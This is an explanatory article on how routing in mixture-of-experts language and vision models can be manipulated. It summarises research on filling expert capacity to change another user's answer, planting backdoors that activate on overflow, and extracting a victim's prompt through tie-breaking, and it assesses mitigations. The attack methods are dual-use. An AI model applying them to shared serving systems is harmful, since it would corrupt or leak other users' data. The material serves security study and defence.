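# Adversarial manipulation of expert routing in sparse mixture-of-experts models

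## How does a mixture-of-experts network choose which experts process an input?

In a sparse mixture-of-experts neural network, some layers contain several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and run only a few of them on any given input. A small learned function, the router (or gating network), chooses which experts run. Adversarial manipulation of expert routing is a deliberate attempt to influence that choice, or to plant harmful behaviour in the experts the router selects. An attacker might want to corrupt another user's answer, slow down a service, or bring out behaviour that the developers trained the model to suppress.

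The design is meant to save computation. In a "dense" network, every parameter processes every input, so a larger model needs more computation. A sparse network can hold many more parameters than it uses on any one input. Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight language model introduced in *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2024), has 47 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them on each token. A token is the unit processed by a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and is either a piece of text or a patch of an image.

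The idea dates to 1991, when Jacobs and colleagues proposed a set of local experts with a gating network over them. In most of the work that followed, the mixture was the whole model. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues made it a sparse layer inside a larger language model, with up to thousands of experts but only a handful running per input. In one series of tests, they held computation roughly constant, with four experts active, and raised the total number of experts to 4,096. The largest model had 24% lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) on the test set.

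### The layer and its router

In a transformer the mixture-of-experts layer usually takes the place of the feed-forward block, the part that processes each token separately. In the notation of Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, the layer computes

MoE(z) = Σ g_i(z) · e_i(z), summed over the experts i = 1, …, n.

Here z is the list of d numbers that represents a token at that depth of the network. Expert i, written e_i, turns one list of d numbers into another. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its gate weight, g_i(z), and adds up the results. The layer is sparse when most of the gate weights are zero, which lets the computer skip the experts with zero weight.

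In Mixtral, the router is a single matrix with d rows and n columns. Multiplying z by this matrix gives one score per expert. The router keeps the k highest scores (top-k selection) and applies the softmax function to them, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so that the k gate weights are positive and add up to one. Mixtral has d = 4,096, n = 8 and k = 2, so each router has 32,768 parameters. The routers in all 32 layers together have about a million of the model's 47 billion parameters.

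Suppose a layer with four experts gives a token the scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. A softmax converts these to weights of 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. With k = 2, only the two highest-scoring experts run, and their gate weights are renormalised to sum to 1, giving 0.73 and 0.27.

*Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) does not renormalise. It sends each token to only one expert (k = 1) and multiplies that expert's output by its original weight, which would be 0.61 in the example. Renormalising would always make this single weight 1, so training could not determine whether the router's score had been too high or too low.

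Shazeer and colleagues found experts that specialised by syntax and meaning, but Jiang and colleagues saw almost no difference in Mixtral's expert assignments between physics-style papers written in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. The patterns they found in Mixtral were closer to grammar. The word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, as did the indentation of code. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share experts. In the middle layer, two consecutive tokens had the same top-scoring expert between 24% and 28% of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance. This analysis was small and covered only one model, but it suggests that an attacker cannot simply guess from the topic of a text which experts will handle it.

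### Token-choice and expert-choice routing

The procedure above is token-choice routing, in which each token goes to the k experts that score highest for it, independently of the other tokens. In 2022, Zhou, Lei and colleagues reversed this in *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing*. Under expert-choice routing, each expert takes the K tokens that score highest for it from the batch, the group of inputs that the hardware processes together.

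The invented scores below, for six tokens and three experts, illustrate the difference between token-choice and expert-choice routing. Token-choice assigns each token to one expert (k = 1), and expert-choice assigns two tokens to each expert (K = 2), so both make six assignments in total.

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Token-choice sends it to | Expert-choice sends it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
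| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 and 3 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | none |
| E | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 2 | 2 |
| F | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 3 | 3 |

Token-choice gives expert 1 four tokens and the other two experts one each. Expert-choice gives every expert exactly two, but token B gets two experts, token C gets only its second-best expert, and token D gets none. Whether D is processed also depends on the other tokens. If B were replaced with a token that scored 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10, and D stayed the same, expert 3 would have room for D and would process it.

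Zhou and colleagues wanted this uneven treatment because they thought some tokens deserve more computation than others. In one of their models, most tokens went to one or two experts, 23% to three or four, and about 3% to more than four. Training converged more than twice as fast as with top-2 token-choice. They also acknowledged that their method has a serious limitation for chatbots. It picks the best K tokens by looking at the whole text, including later tokens that a model writing one token at a time has not yet produced.

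### Shared experts and current models

Some networks add a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of the router's decision. It is meant to store common knowledge once, so that the routed experts don't each have to learn it. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, each shared expert replaces one of the routed experts a token would otherwise use, so the computation per token stays the same. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) reports that turning one expert of an existing design into a shared one improved results on most benchmarks. These benchmarks measured ordinary performance, not resistance to attack, but shared experts are relevant to attacks because a token that loses its routed experts is still processed by the shared one.

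Shared experts are optional. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large Alibaba model with 128 small experts and no shared one. Mixtral's figures in the table come from Jiang and colleagues. The others come from *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, a 2026 survey by Pan, Li and colleagues that lists open models up to October 2025.

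| Model | Routed experts per layer | k | Shared experts | Parameters used per token / total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral AI) | 8 | 2 | 0 | 13 / 47 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 8 | 1 | 37 / 671 billion |
| Llama 4, larger version (Meta) | 128 | 1 | 1 | 17 / 400 billion |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 128 | 8 | 0 | 22 / 235 billion |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 384 | 8 | 1 | 32 billion / 1 trillion |
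| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 128 | 4 | 0 | 5.1 / 117 billion |
| Qwen3-Next (Alibaba) | 512 | 10 | 1 | 3 / 80 billion |
| MiniMax-M2 | 256 | 8 | 0 | 10 / 229 billion |

Mixtral runs a quarter of its experts on each token, while DeepSeek-V3 runs about 3%. A Mixtral layer can pick 28 different pairs of experts and a DeepSeek-V3 layer about 410 trillion different sets of eight, so I would not assume that a routing attack on one behaves the same way on the other. The smaller design remains common among downloaded models. In *RepetitionCurse*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 139 configuration files of mixture-of-experts models with over 1,000 downloads each from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and more than half followed the Mixtral pattern with eight experts or fewer.

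### Why balance in training does not guarantee balance in use

Left alone, a router tends to favour a few experts. Shazeer and colleagues observed that the habit feeds itself: the favoured experts receive more training, improve faster and so attract still more tokens. Developers counter this with a load-balancing loss, an extra penalty that they add to the quantity that training minimises. In the version of Fedus and colleagues the penalty is

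α · n · Σ f_i · P_i, summed over the experts,

where f_i is the fraction of tokens that went to expert i, P_i is the average softmax weight of expert i over all tokens in the batch, and α is a small constant, 0.01 in their experiments. For the six tokens above under token-choice, the fractions are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6 and the average weights are 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275. The sum times n comes to about 1.18. With perfectly even routing it would be 1, so training pushes the router's weights a little way towards evenness at every step.

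The load-balancing loss works by changing weights during training. Once the model is in service its weights are fixed, and plain token-choice routing has no way to send a token elsewhere when its best expert is busy. The router has only learned scores that come out balanced on text like its training text. Huang and colleagues confirmed on Mixtral that ordinary documents spread fairly evenly over the experts, while unusual, highly repetitive input piles up on a few. DeepSeek's models use a different method, a bias for each expert that helps balance the load (*DeepSeek*, 2025). A bias that stays fixed after training has the same limitation, because it adds the same amount to an expert's score for every token and cannot react to an odd batch. Expert-choice routing needs no load-balancing loss, because every expert takes exactly K tokens in service as well as in training.

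### Expert capacity and token 39

Token-choice systems can also impose a hard limit that does apply in service. Expert capacity is the largest number of tokens that an expert may process in one batch. Fedus and colleagues needed one because their processors required them to fix the size of every array in advance, while the number of tokens per expert varies from batch to batch. Hayes and colleagues write the limit as

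B_e = round(kCBT/n),

where B is the number of inputs in the batch, T the number of tokens in each, and C a slack factor. The product kBT is the number of places that the tokens ask for, and dividing by n gives each expert's even share. A value of C above 1 leaves room for some imbalance.

A network with n = 8 experts might route each token to k = 2 of them and use a capacity factor of C = 1.6. A batch of 8 inputs with 12 tokens each has 96 tokens, which makes 192 assignments, or an average of 24 per expert. Multiplying this average by C gives 38.4, which rounds down to a capacity of 38 tokens per expert.

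Now suppose that 39 of the 96 tokens score highest for expert 2, which has room for 38. In the common procedure that Hayes and colleagues describe, the system goes through the batch in order, sending each token to its top-scoring expert, and then goes through it again for the second choices. Expert 2 is full when the 39th token arrives, so it skips that token, which is called token dropping. The token's representation still passes on through the residual connection, a direct path that adds a layer's input to its output. The dropped token may still get its second choice on the next pass, but if that expert is full too, the routed experts contribute nothing to it at this layer. Instead of dropping a token, a system can also send it to another expert that still has room.

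The eight experts have 304 places in total for 192 requests, so at least 112 places stay empty even though expert 2 drops token 39. The cause is the token's position in the batch. If it had come first, expert 2 would have processed it and dropped another token.

It is not entirely clear how often ordinary text sends an expert more tokens than it has capacity for. Fedus and colleagues typically saw fewer than 1% of tokens dropped, while Zhou and colleagues reported that some experts in token-choice routing ran 20% to 40% over capacity. These figures need not conflict, because the first is a share of all tokens under a well-tuned balancing loss and the second describes the most overloaded experts. Zhou and colleagues were also particularly concerned with early training. Neither figure measures what happens when someone overloads an expert on purpose.

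Whether tokens are dropped also depends on the software as much as on the model, so the same weights may drop tokens on one system and never on another. Mixtral's default implementation sets no capacity limit, as Hayes and colleagues noted, and specialised code for graphics processors can handle experts with different numbers of tokens.

### Three ways to steer a routing decision

An attacker can influence the router through other inputs in the same batch, through the input itself, or through weights changed before deployment. The difficulty of each method depends partly on what the attacker can see. An attacker with white-box access sees the model's weights and internal values, including the router's scores, while one with black-box access sees only outputs. Anyone can get white-box access to an open-weight model by downloading it, even if they plan to attack someone else's service that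 runs the same weights.

Steering through neighbours works only if a token's experts depend on the rest of the batch, as they do under expert-choice routing or under a capacity limit smaller than the batch. Without changing the victim's input, the attacker sends other inputs that fill the experts the victim's tokens would have used. These inputs must share a batch with the victim's and, in the procedure above, work best when they come before it. Hayes and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled the order of the batch and every other input in it. Their main attack is black-box in that it doesn't need the model's weights, but it does need the model's scores for possible next tokens on the victim's input, which is much more than an ordinary user can see of a stranger's conversation. To fill a particular expert, their attacker needed white-box access. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture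 of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) attacks expert-choice routing and assumes white-box access, control over placement in the batch, and the ability to have the victim's input processed repeatedly alongside the attacker's own. These assumptions are strong, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge.

An attacker can steer routing through the input without a shared batch, because the router computes its scores from the token's own representation. In the four-expert example, the second-best expert led the third by 0.5, so a change to the input that closes that gap swaps one expert for the other. The effect on the output depends on how differently the two experts treat the token. An attacker with white-box access can calculate which changes close the gap fastest, because the scores respond smoothly to small changes in z even though the selection changes abruptly. This control is coarser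 for text, where users submit whole tokens rather than values of z, than for images, which they can alter by tiny amounts.

A cruder version of the attack requires no knowledge of the model, only the ability to submit requests to a public service. Huang and colleagues repeated a single token many times, which makes the representations nearly identical and sends them all to the same few experts. The attacker cannot choose which experts these are. The attack matters mainly where a service uses expert parallelism, which places different experts of one layer on different processors.

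Changing the weights before deployment is the most demanding of the three in one respect, because the attacker must be able to change the model, not just query it. They could do this by altering the training data, or by modifying an open-weight model and persuading others to use the copy. This is plausible because Mixtral's licence lets anyone use it freely, and the 13 models that Huang and colleagues tested include versions that third parties had fine-tuned. An attacker who edits the weights directly has white-box access and can alter the router, the experts or both, while one who only poisons the training data may know much less about the resulting model.

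A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Once the altered model is running, the attacker only needs to get the trigger into an input, and does not need to control the batch or see the model's internal values. An operator who takes the weights from the original developer and checks that the files match is protected against tampered copies, but not against poisoned data that the developer unknowingly trained on.

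## Can one user's input change the answer another user gets?

One user's input can change another user's answer if both inputs are in the same batch and the system caps the number of tokens an expert may process. Hayes and colleagues demonstrated this on Mixtral in a NeurIPS 2024 workshop paper. They rightly describe it as a proof of concept in a "toy experimental setting".

### How a full expert links two prompts

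Suppose a batch holds a two-token prompt from an attacker and another from a victim. The layer has two experts and sends each token to one of them (k = 1). Each expert has room for two tokens, its even share of the four. The router scores expert 1 highest for both of the victim's tokens.

| Order in the batch | Attacker's tokens score highest for | Expert 1 processes | Expert 2 processes |
|---|---|---|---|
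| Attacker, victim | Expert 2 | Both victim tokens | Both attacker tokens |
| Attacker, victim | Expert 1 | Both attacker tokens | Nothing |
| Victim, attacker | Expert 1 | Both victim tokens | Nothing |

In the second row, the attacker's prompt fills expert 1 before the system reaches the victim's prompt. Expert 1 then skips both of the victim's tokens, although expert 2 is idle. For each skipped token z, the layer outputs only z instead of z + g₁(z)·e₁(z). Later layers use this altered output, so the difference can reach the model's scores for the next word. A system that sends overflow to another expert would use expert 2 instead, which also changes the result because the two experts compute different functions.

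The third row has the same two prompts in the opposite order, and the victim loses nothing. With k = 1, the first prompt in a batch is safe as long as it doesn't overfill an expert by itself.

That protection weakens when k is above 1. Suppose the two experts still have two places each, but every token is meant to go to both, and the victim's tokens come first in the batch. The victim's tokens score highest for expert 1 and the attacker's for expert 2. The system assigns every token's first choice before any second choices, so the victim's tokens fill expert 1 and the attacker's fill expert 2. Expert 2 is then full when the system reaches the victim's second choice, and the victim's tokens get one expert instead of two despite coming first. The damage should usually be smaller than losing a first choice, because the lost expert has the lower gate weight (0.27 against 0.73 in the four-expert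 example of the previous section).

Designers knew about this dependence before anyone exploited it. In *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*, Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) pointed out that tokens from different inputs compete for places in the experts, so a capped model is deterministic for a whole batch but not for a single input. They treated this as a technical drawback and didn't discuss malicious users.

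### Changing Mixtral's answer to 1+1

By default, Mixtral doesn't limit how many tokens each expert can process, so Hayes and colleagues added a limit of 38. The attacker wrote seven of the batch's eight prompts and chose the order of all eight. The victim's prompt ended in "1+1=", and without the attack, the model answered "2".

The attacker then ran a black-box random search for 1,000 steps. At each step, the search altered the attacking prompts, ran the batch, and kept the change if the scores for the victim's next token had moved in the direction the attacker wanted. By the end, the model answered "1".

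The team repeated the attack with different caps. It worked when the cap was 0.2 or 0.4 of the tokens in the batch and failed at 0.5 and above. The cap of 38 is 0.4 of a batch of 96 tokens (12 per prompt). The other numbers below follow from the capacity formula, with k = 2 and eight experts. The fourth column gives an upper limit, because the attacker's 84 tokens can fill at most 168 places.

| Cap as a share of the batch | Tokens per expert | Slack factor C | Most experts the attacker could fill | Attack |
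|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19 | 0.8 | 8 | Worked |
| 0.4 | 38 | 1.6 | 4 | Worked |
| 0.5 | 48 | 2.0 | 3 | Failed |

The attack's success at 0.2 is the least surprising of these results. Eight experts with 19 places each have 152 places in total, but the batch needs 192, so at least 40 requests would go unmet even if the other inputs in the batch were harmless. The 0.4 result is more informative because the experts have more than enough places overall, so the attacker has to create the shortage.

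The failure at 0.5 doesn't show that a cap of 48 is safe. In principle, an attacker with 84 tokens could still fill three experts. The failed attack used a random search against one short prompt, and a more informed search might do better.

The attacking prompts were also tested against two other victim prompts and changed the answer to only one. That is too few prompts to estimate how often an attack prepared in advance would work on a stranger's question. The attack also failed when the victim's prompt came first in the batch. This fits the mechanism, because a 12-token prompt at the front can't fill an expert's 38 places by itself, so its tokens always get their first-choice experts. Their second choices were still exposed, but the search didn't find an attack that exploited this.

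A shared batch can change an answer even when no expert is full. This sometimes happens in models that have no experts, because the batch a prompt runs in can affect how the processor rounds numbers. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured the effect on three small language models, none of them a mixture of experts, using ordinary requests and no attacker. Automatic scoring suggested that 0.51% of the safety-related results changed with the batch. One reviewer read 63 candidate cases and judged only 17 to be real changes, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. In a separate check, Kadadekar reran 55 unstable cases with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The standard version reproduced 22 of the changes, and a version whose calculations don't vary with the batch reproduced none.

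Any test of overflow must therefore rule out rounding as the cause, especially a test that tries 1,000 variations and keeps the ones that help. But rounding is unlikely to explain the Mixtral result, because rounding errors occur with or without a cap, and the attack stopped working once the cap reached half the batch.

### Keeping a prompt out of a chosen expert

An attacker may want to deny the victim a particular expert rather than cause a wrong answer, and Hayes and colleagues tested this separately. White-box access makes the search much more direct, because the attacker can count how many of the victim's tokens still reach the expert and keep any change that lowers the number. In their test, the attacker shut six of the victim's tokens out of the expert within 28 steps.

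The 28 steps are not comparable with the first attack's 1,000, because the two attacks had different goals and assumed different attacker knowledge. The test also measured only where tokens were routed, and rerouting a token does not necessarily harm the answer. In Mixtral each token normally has a second expert and always has its residual connection, so losing one expert may not ruin the answer. The damage depends on what the missing expert contributes, and for most experts nobody knows that in advance.

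The follow-up attack on expert-choice routing made this kind of control more precise. Yona and colleagues prepared "blocking sequences", runs of tokens that score highly for one expert, and used them to fill that expert until only one place remained for the token they were interested in.

### Which mitigations remove the dependence

Hayes and colleagues examined several mitigations and concluded that some nullify the attack and others make it much less efficient. Removing the cap is the one that clearly nullifies it, because no expert can then be full, and under token-choice routing nothing else in the router connects one prompt to another.

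Operators may still add a cap for speed, because when experts run on different processors, all the processors wait for the busiest one. In *Capacity-Aware Inference*, He, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran a version of Mixtral on eight graphics processors and capped each expert at 1.5 times its even share. The model ran 1.87 times as fast, and its average score on nine benchmarks fell from 74.3 to 73.8. Given those results, an operator who had not considered attackers would probably turn the cap on.

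Shuffling the batch helps by taking away the attacker's control over order, but chance will still put the attacker's prompts ahead of the victim's some of the time. In the batch of eight 12-token prompts with a cap of 38, suppose an attacker has given all seven attacking prompts the same top expert. Three of them ahead of the victim take 36 of that expert's places, and four take all 38. In a random order, the victim has at least three prompts ahead of it in five cases out of eight. A real attack would be much less effective than this ideal one, so shuffling should weaken it more than the example suggests. But an attacker who can keep sending prompts gets a new random order with every batch.

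More slack makes experts harder to fill, and the failures at 0.5 and above are evidence that this works against a weak search. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) recommends slack mainly when a model is adapted to data unlike its original training data, but that addresses accidental imbalance rather than deliberate overload. Slack guarantees no overflow only when C reaches n/k, which is 4 for Mixtral and 32 for DeepSeek-V3. Each expert then has room for the entire batch, so the cap has no effect. Even harmless text can need a lot of room. In OLMoE, an open model with 64 experts per layer, He and colleagues found experts with more than seven times the average load on ordinary test questions.

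A system can also change the rule for which tokens get dropped. He and colleagues compared four rules on OLMoE: drop the last tokens in the batch, the first tokens, random tokens, or the tokens with the lowest gate weights for the full expert. Without a cap, the model averaged 64.0 across eight benchmarks.

| Cap, as a multiple of the even share | Drop the last | Drop the first | Drop at random | Drop the lowest weights |
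|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 60.8 | 60.8 | 61.3 | 64.0 |
| 1.5 | 55.1 | 56.0 | 59.1 | 63.1 |
| 1.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 | 53.1 | 61.1 |

Dropping the tokens with the lowest gate weights is clearly best for ordinary accuracy. He and colleagues also favour it because shuffling the batch doesn't change which tokens the expert drops, and they cite the Mixtral attack on this point. But their experiments had no attacker, and I would not count the rule as a defence. An attacker whose tokens had higher gate weights for the expert than the victim's would take the expert's places from anywhere in the batch, so the first prompt would lose the protection it has under the usual order.

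The router could introduce randomness one step earlier, by sampling each token's experts with probabilities equal to their softmax weights. An attacker could then no longer predict exactly where the attacking tokens would go. But a token with most of its weight on one expert would still usually go there, and the victim's own tokens would sometimes go to poorly suited experts even when there was no attack.

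A system can keep a cap and still remove the dependence between users by preventing their tokens from competing for the same places. Puigcerver and colleagues note that tokens compete within whatever group the system routes together. If each prompt were its own group, other users' tokens could not fill its experts. However, uneven demand for experts averages out less in a smaller group. A 12-token prompt in Mixtral with C = 1.6 would get five places per expert, and since neighbouring tokens often share an expert, the prompt could overflow one by itself. Puigcerver and colleagues give a related reason why larger groups usually perform better, which is that they give the router more freedom.

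"From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts" proposes Soft MoE, a design that doesn't drop tokens. Each expert processes several weighted averages of all the tokens in one input, and the layer then mixes the results back into each token. The averages include no tokens from other inputs. Soft MoE was tested mainly on images. Like expert-choice routing, it is poorly suited to chatbots, because the averages include later tokens, which a chatbot hasn't generated yet.

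An operator could check directly whether a model keeps users apart. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) built a tool that analyses a model's computation graph and tries to prove that no input in a batch can affect another. They designed it to counter a different attack, in which someone edits the architecture to copy data between users, and they regard the mixture-of-experts leak as real but inefficient. The tool is still relevant because its proof doesn't depend on guessing the attack. Applied to models on Hugging Face, it found more than 200 that unintentionally leak information across a batch through dynamic quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits using a scale computed while the model runs. A shared expert cap breaks the same isolation, so the tool should also be unable to prove isolation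 for a model with the cap in its graph. It would miss a cap that the serving software applies outside the graph.

### Tests since 2024

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have replicated the Mixtral experiment or run it with longer prompts, larger batches or a newer language model. The claim that one user can change another's answer by filling an expert rests on a few short prompts in one model with an added cap on expert capacity.

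The closest later work, *Capacity Overflow* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), uses overflow for a different purpose, to activate a backdoor in image classifiers that the attacker supplies. An early mixture-of-experts layer is trained to assign any image with a small added patch to a class the attacker chooses. A deeper layer is trained to cancel that effect, but it can do so only when its experts process all the tokens the router sends them. When a large batch makes those experts overflow, the cancellation fails and the model assigns patched images to the attacker's class.

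The experiments covered two architectures, V-MoE and Swin-MoE, using everyday images and traffic signs. In batches of up to 32 images, the models assigned between 3.1% and 8.9% of the images with the patch to the attacker's class, compared with 76% to 87% in batches of 128. Accuracy on normal images fell by at most 1.3 percentage points. The evidence that overflow can switch off a particular computation inside a network is much stronger here than in the Mixtral test, because the work covers four combinations of model and dataset and tests a wide range of cap values.

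The results are weaker evidence that large batches are dangerous in themselves. Expert capacity grows in proportion to batch size, so a bigger batch doesn't cause overflow unless the slack factor also changes. The attacker's settings cut that factor from about 0.8 for small batches to 0.3 for large ones (0.2 in one configuration). With the factor held at 0.3, the attack's success rate on V-MoE was 87.0% in batches of both 64 and 128. At the usual factor of 1.05, the rate stayed below 5% in all four configurations.

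The attacker also reversed the drop order, so that a full expert discarded the tokens with the highest weights first. At a factor of 0.3, this raised the attack's success rate from 42.0% to 83.6% for Swin-MoE and from 69.4% to 87.0% for V-MoE. The backdoor would have stayed mostly dormant if an operator had loaded the same weights into their own software with a normal cap and drop order.

Zou and colleagues did not test whether one user's prompt can push out another user's tokens. Their attack relies on a planted weakness that any busy batch can trigger, even if the other prompts in it are harmless. They recommend that auditors test a model at several batch sizes and caps, including settings that force experts to overflow. This would also help with the cross-user attack, since testing one prompt at a time can't reveal either problem. They leave language models to future work, partly because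 the software that serves them doesn't always expose the cap as a setting or give it the same meaning.

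## Can shared batches reveal another user's prompt?

In a laboratory test, Yona and colleagues recovered a victim's short messages letter by letter from a batch shared with an attacker. The attacker needed to see only the output for their own text. They tested guesses about the victim's message by exploiting the competition for places in an expert, which Hayes and colleagues had earlier used to change another user's answer. The leak depends on expert-choice routing, and the demonstration used a small, modified fragment of Mixtral.

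### How a tie gives away a token

The number of places in each expert follows from the formula

K = BLγ/N,

where B is the number of sequences in the batch, L the length of the longest one in tokens, N the number of experts, and γ the average number of experts per token. With 32 sequences of 20 tokens, γ = 1 and 8 experts, K = 32 × 20 × 1 / 8 = 80. Each expert ranks all 640 tokens and takes the top 80.

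Suppose an expert has 80 places, and 79 go to tokens that score higher than a certain token in the victim's message. The attacker knows the text before that token and submits a copy of it followed by a guess at the token. A model that writes one token at a time computes each token's representation from that token and the ones before it, so a correct guess has the same representation and score as the victim's token. The two tie for the last place, and the software gives it to whichever comes first in the batch.

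| Score of the guess, compared with the victim's token | Position of the guess | What happens to the guess | What happens to the victim's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | First | Processed | Dropped |
| Higher | Second | Processed | Dropped |
| Lower | First | Dropped | Processed |
| Lower | Second | Dropped | Processed |
| Equal | First | Processed | Dropped |
| Equal | Second | Dropped | Processed |

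The attacker runs the batch twice, once with the guess ahead of the victim's message and once behind it, and checks whether the expert processed the guess each time. The expert processes a correct guess only when it comes first, while the order makes no difference to a wrong one. The attacker then adds the confirmed token to the known text, which is empty at the start, and guesses the next token.

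Setting up the tie takes most of the batch. A batch of 32 holds the victim's message, the attacker's guess, one padding sequence and 29 blocking sequences, which are runs of tokens that score highly for the chosen expert. To fill 79 places, each blocking sequence needs two or three such tokens. The padding sequence only needs to be long. Because K grows with L, its length gives every expert more places, so the victim's tokens are less likely to be dropped by accident.

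The attacker also has to guess how many of the victim's own tokens rank above the one under attack, because those tokens take up places too. Each guess therefore consists of a token and a position in the expert's ranking, and the tie appears only when both are right.

### Recovering a thousand words

Yona and colleagues tested the attack on the first two transformer blocks of Mixtral, replacing its token-choice router with an expert-choice one. The secret messages were the 1,000 most common English words, with one character per token. The attacker guessed each character from 27 candidates, the lowercase letters and the space.

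The attack recovered 996 of the 1,000 words and 4,833 of the 4,838 characters. It missed one letter in a four-letter word and four letters in nine-letter words. The attacker varied the padding from 20 to 60 tokens, which set K between 80 and 240, and used all eight experts in the first layer. With fewer experts, the success rate was below 99%.

The best single padding length was 40 tokens. With less padding, the experts have fewer places and drop more of the victim's tokens by default. With more padding, the attacker needs longer blocking sequences, whose surplus tokens disturb the routing of the victim's message.

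The near-perfect score shows that the tie is a dependable signal once an attacker can produce it, but it is much weaker evidence that the attack would work on real prompts. The longest word tested had 11 letters. Mixtral's full vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, about 1,200 times as many candidates as the attacker had to consider here.

### What the attack costs

In the worst case, the attacker tries each of V possible tokens at each of M possible positions for every one of the message's M tokens. That makes VM² guesses at two queries each, so the number of queries to the target model grows as O(VM²). For a five-letter word and 27 candidates, the formula gives 675 guesses for one choice of expert and padding. The experiment needed up to about 100 queries per token on average. A 100-token prompt drawn from the full vocabulary would take 320 million guesses, or 640 million queries, and every query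 would have to share a batch with the same victim's prompt.

Most of the computation runs on the attacker's own copy of the model. An output that changes when the order changes does not prove that the guess was right. The change can also come from rounding errors, from the unread remainder of the victim's message crowding other tokens out of an expert, or from identical tokens tying at the edge of a different expert. To rule these out, the attacker has to work out which experts processed the guess in each layer, which the output doesn't show directly. The attacker therefore runs the local copy with every possible combination of experts switched on and off for that token to find the one whose output matches.

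Under expert-choice routing, any subset of the N experts in each of the D layers can take a token. This gives 2^(DN) combinations per guess and a total of O(2^(DN)VM²) local queries. Two layers of eight experts have 2^16, or 65,536, combinations per guess. All 32 layers of Mixtral have 2^256, which is too many for any computer to try.

Yona and colleagues shortened the search even for two layers. They estimated which experts would take the token, then checked only combinations that differed from the estimate in at most four places, which reduced the number from 65,536 to 2,517. They skipped the search when the two outputs were nearly the same. The shortcut would help much less in a deep model. For the full Mixtral, it would leave about 178 million combinations per guess, and the estimate would have to be right about at least 252 of 256 choices.

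A variant of the attack avoids the search and needs fewer queries. An attacker who already has a candidate for the whole message needs to test only its last token, because that token's representation depends on everything before it. The attacker can also work out the routing in advance. The whole attack takes two queries to the target and two to the local copy, whatever the length of the message. It can only confirm a guess, so it would mainly threaten prompts with few plausible versions, such as a form with one blank.

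### The assumptions and which might be relaxed

Yona and colleagues say the attack is currently infeasible against real systems and describe their attacker's capabilities as unrealistic. They expect later work to relax several of their assumptions, but they tested none of the improvements they suggest.

| Assumption | Why the attack needs it | How Yona and colleagues think it could be relaxed |
|---|---|---|
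| The attacker has the model's weights | To find blocking sequences and interpret outputs | Black-box access might be enough, at a higher cost |
| The attacker controls the order of the batch | To swap the guess and the victim's message | Timing, or features of the serving software, might let an attacker influence batches |
| The victim's message runs with the attacker's text every time | To test one guess after another | A binary search over positions and a language model that proposes likely tokens would cut the number of queries |
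| The software rounds the router's weights to five decimal places | To make equal tokens tie exactly | The attacker might learn from tokens that merely rank close together |
| The sorting routine keeps equal items in order | To let batch order break the tie | No specific suggestion, but an attack without exact ties would not need it |
| The model has very few layers | To keep the search for routing combinations small | The attacker could learn a mapping from outputs to routing, or target the last layer |

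The attack relies on how one version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, picks the largest values on an Nvidia graphics processor. This routine preserves the order of equal values only for lists longer than 32 items. On ordinary processors, its treatment of ties was inconsistent. A model with the same weights could therefore leak a prompt on one machine but not on another.

The hardest assumption to meet seems to be that the same prompt is processed repeatedly, because a person normally sends a prompt once. An application that puts the same confidential instructions before every request would come closer to meeting it.

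### Independence or randomness

The first defence Yona and colleagues propose is to keep the users in a batch independent of one another. Routing each user's input as its own group would do this and leave no tie to observe. It would also protect against the overflow attack. Their other proposal is to add randomness to the capacity factor, the batch order, the input or the routing. The attack needs the victim's token to fall exactly at the limit of an expert's capacity, so even a small random change in K would often make it fail.

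They measured neither defence. Independence looks much stronger, because it removes the signal, while randomness only adds noise to it. An attacker who can already have the victim's message processed hundreds of times could repeat each test and average the results, so randomness would increase the number of queries needed without ruling out the attack.

An attacker who can edit the model beforehand doesn't need ties. Küchler and colleagues built altered language models in which a trigger in the attacker's prompt copies the victim's output into the attacker's place in the batch. This "get" attack cannot retrieve the victim's prompt, but a related attack can by pushing the model to repeat the prompt before answering. Their tool for checking isolation doesn't cover leaks through hardware or timing, which they consider out of scope.

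### What expert choices reveal on their own

Making the prompts in a batch fully independent would not hide routing decisions from anyone able to observe them. This exposure is a broader problem than dependence within the batch because it also affects ordinary token-choice routing.

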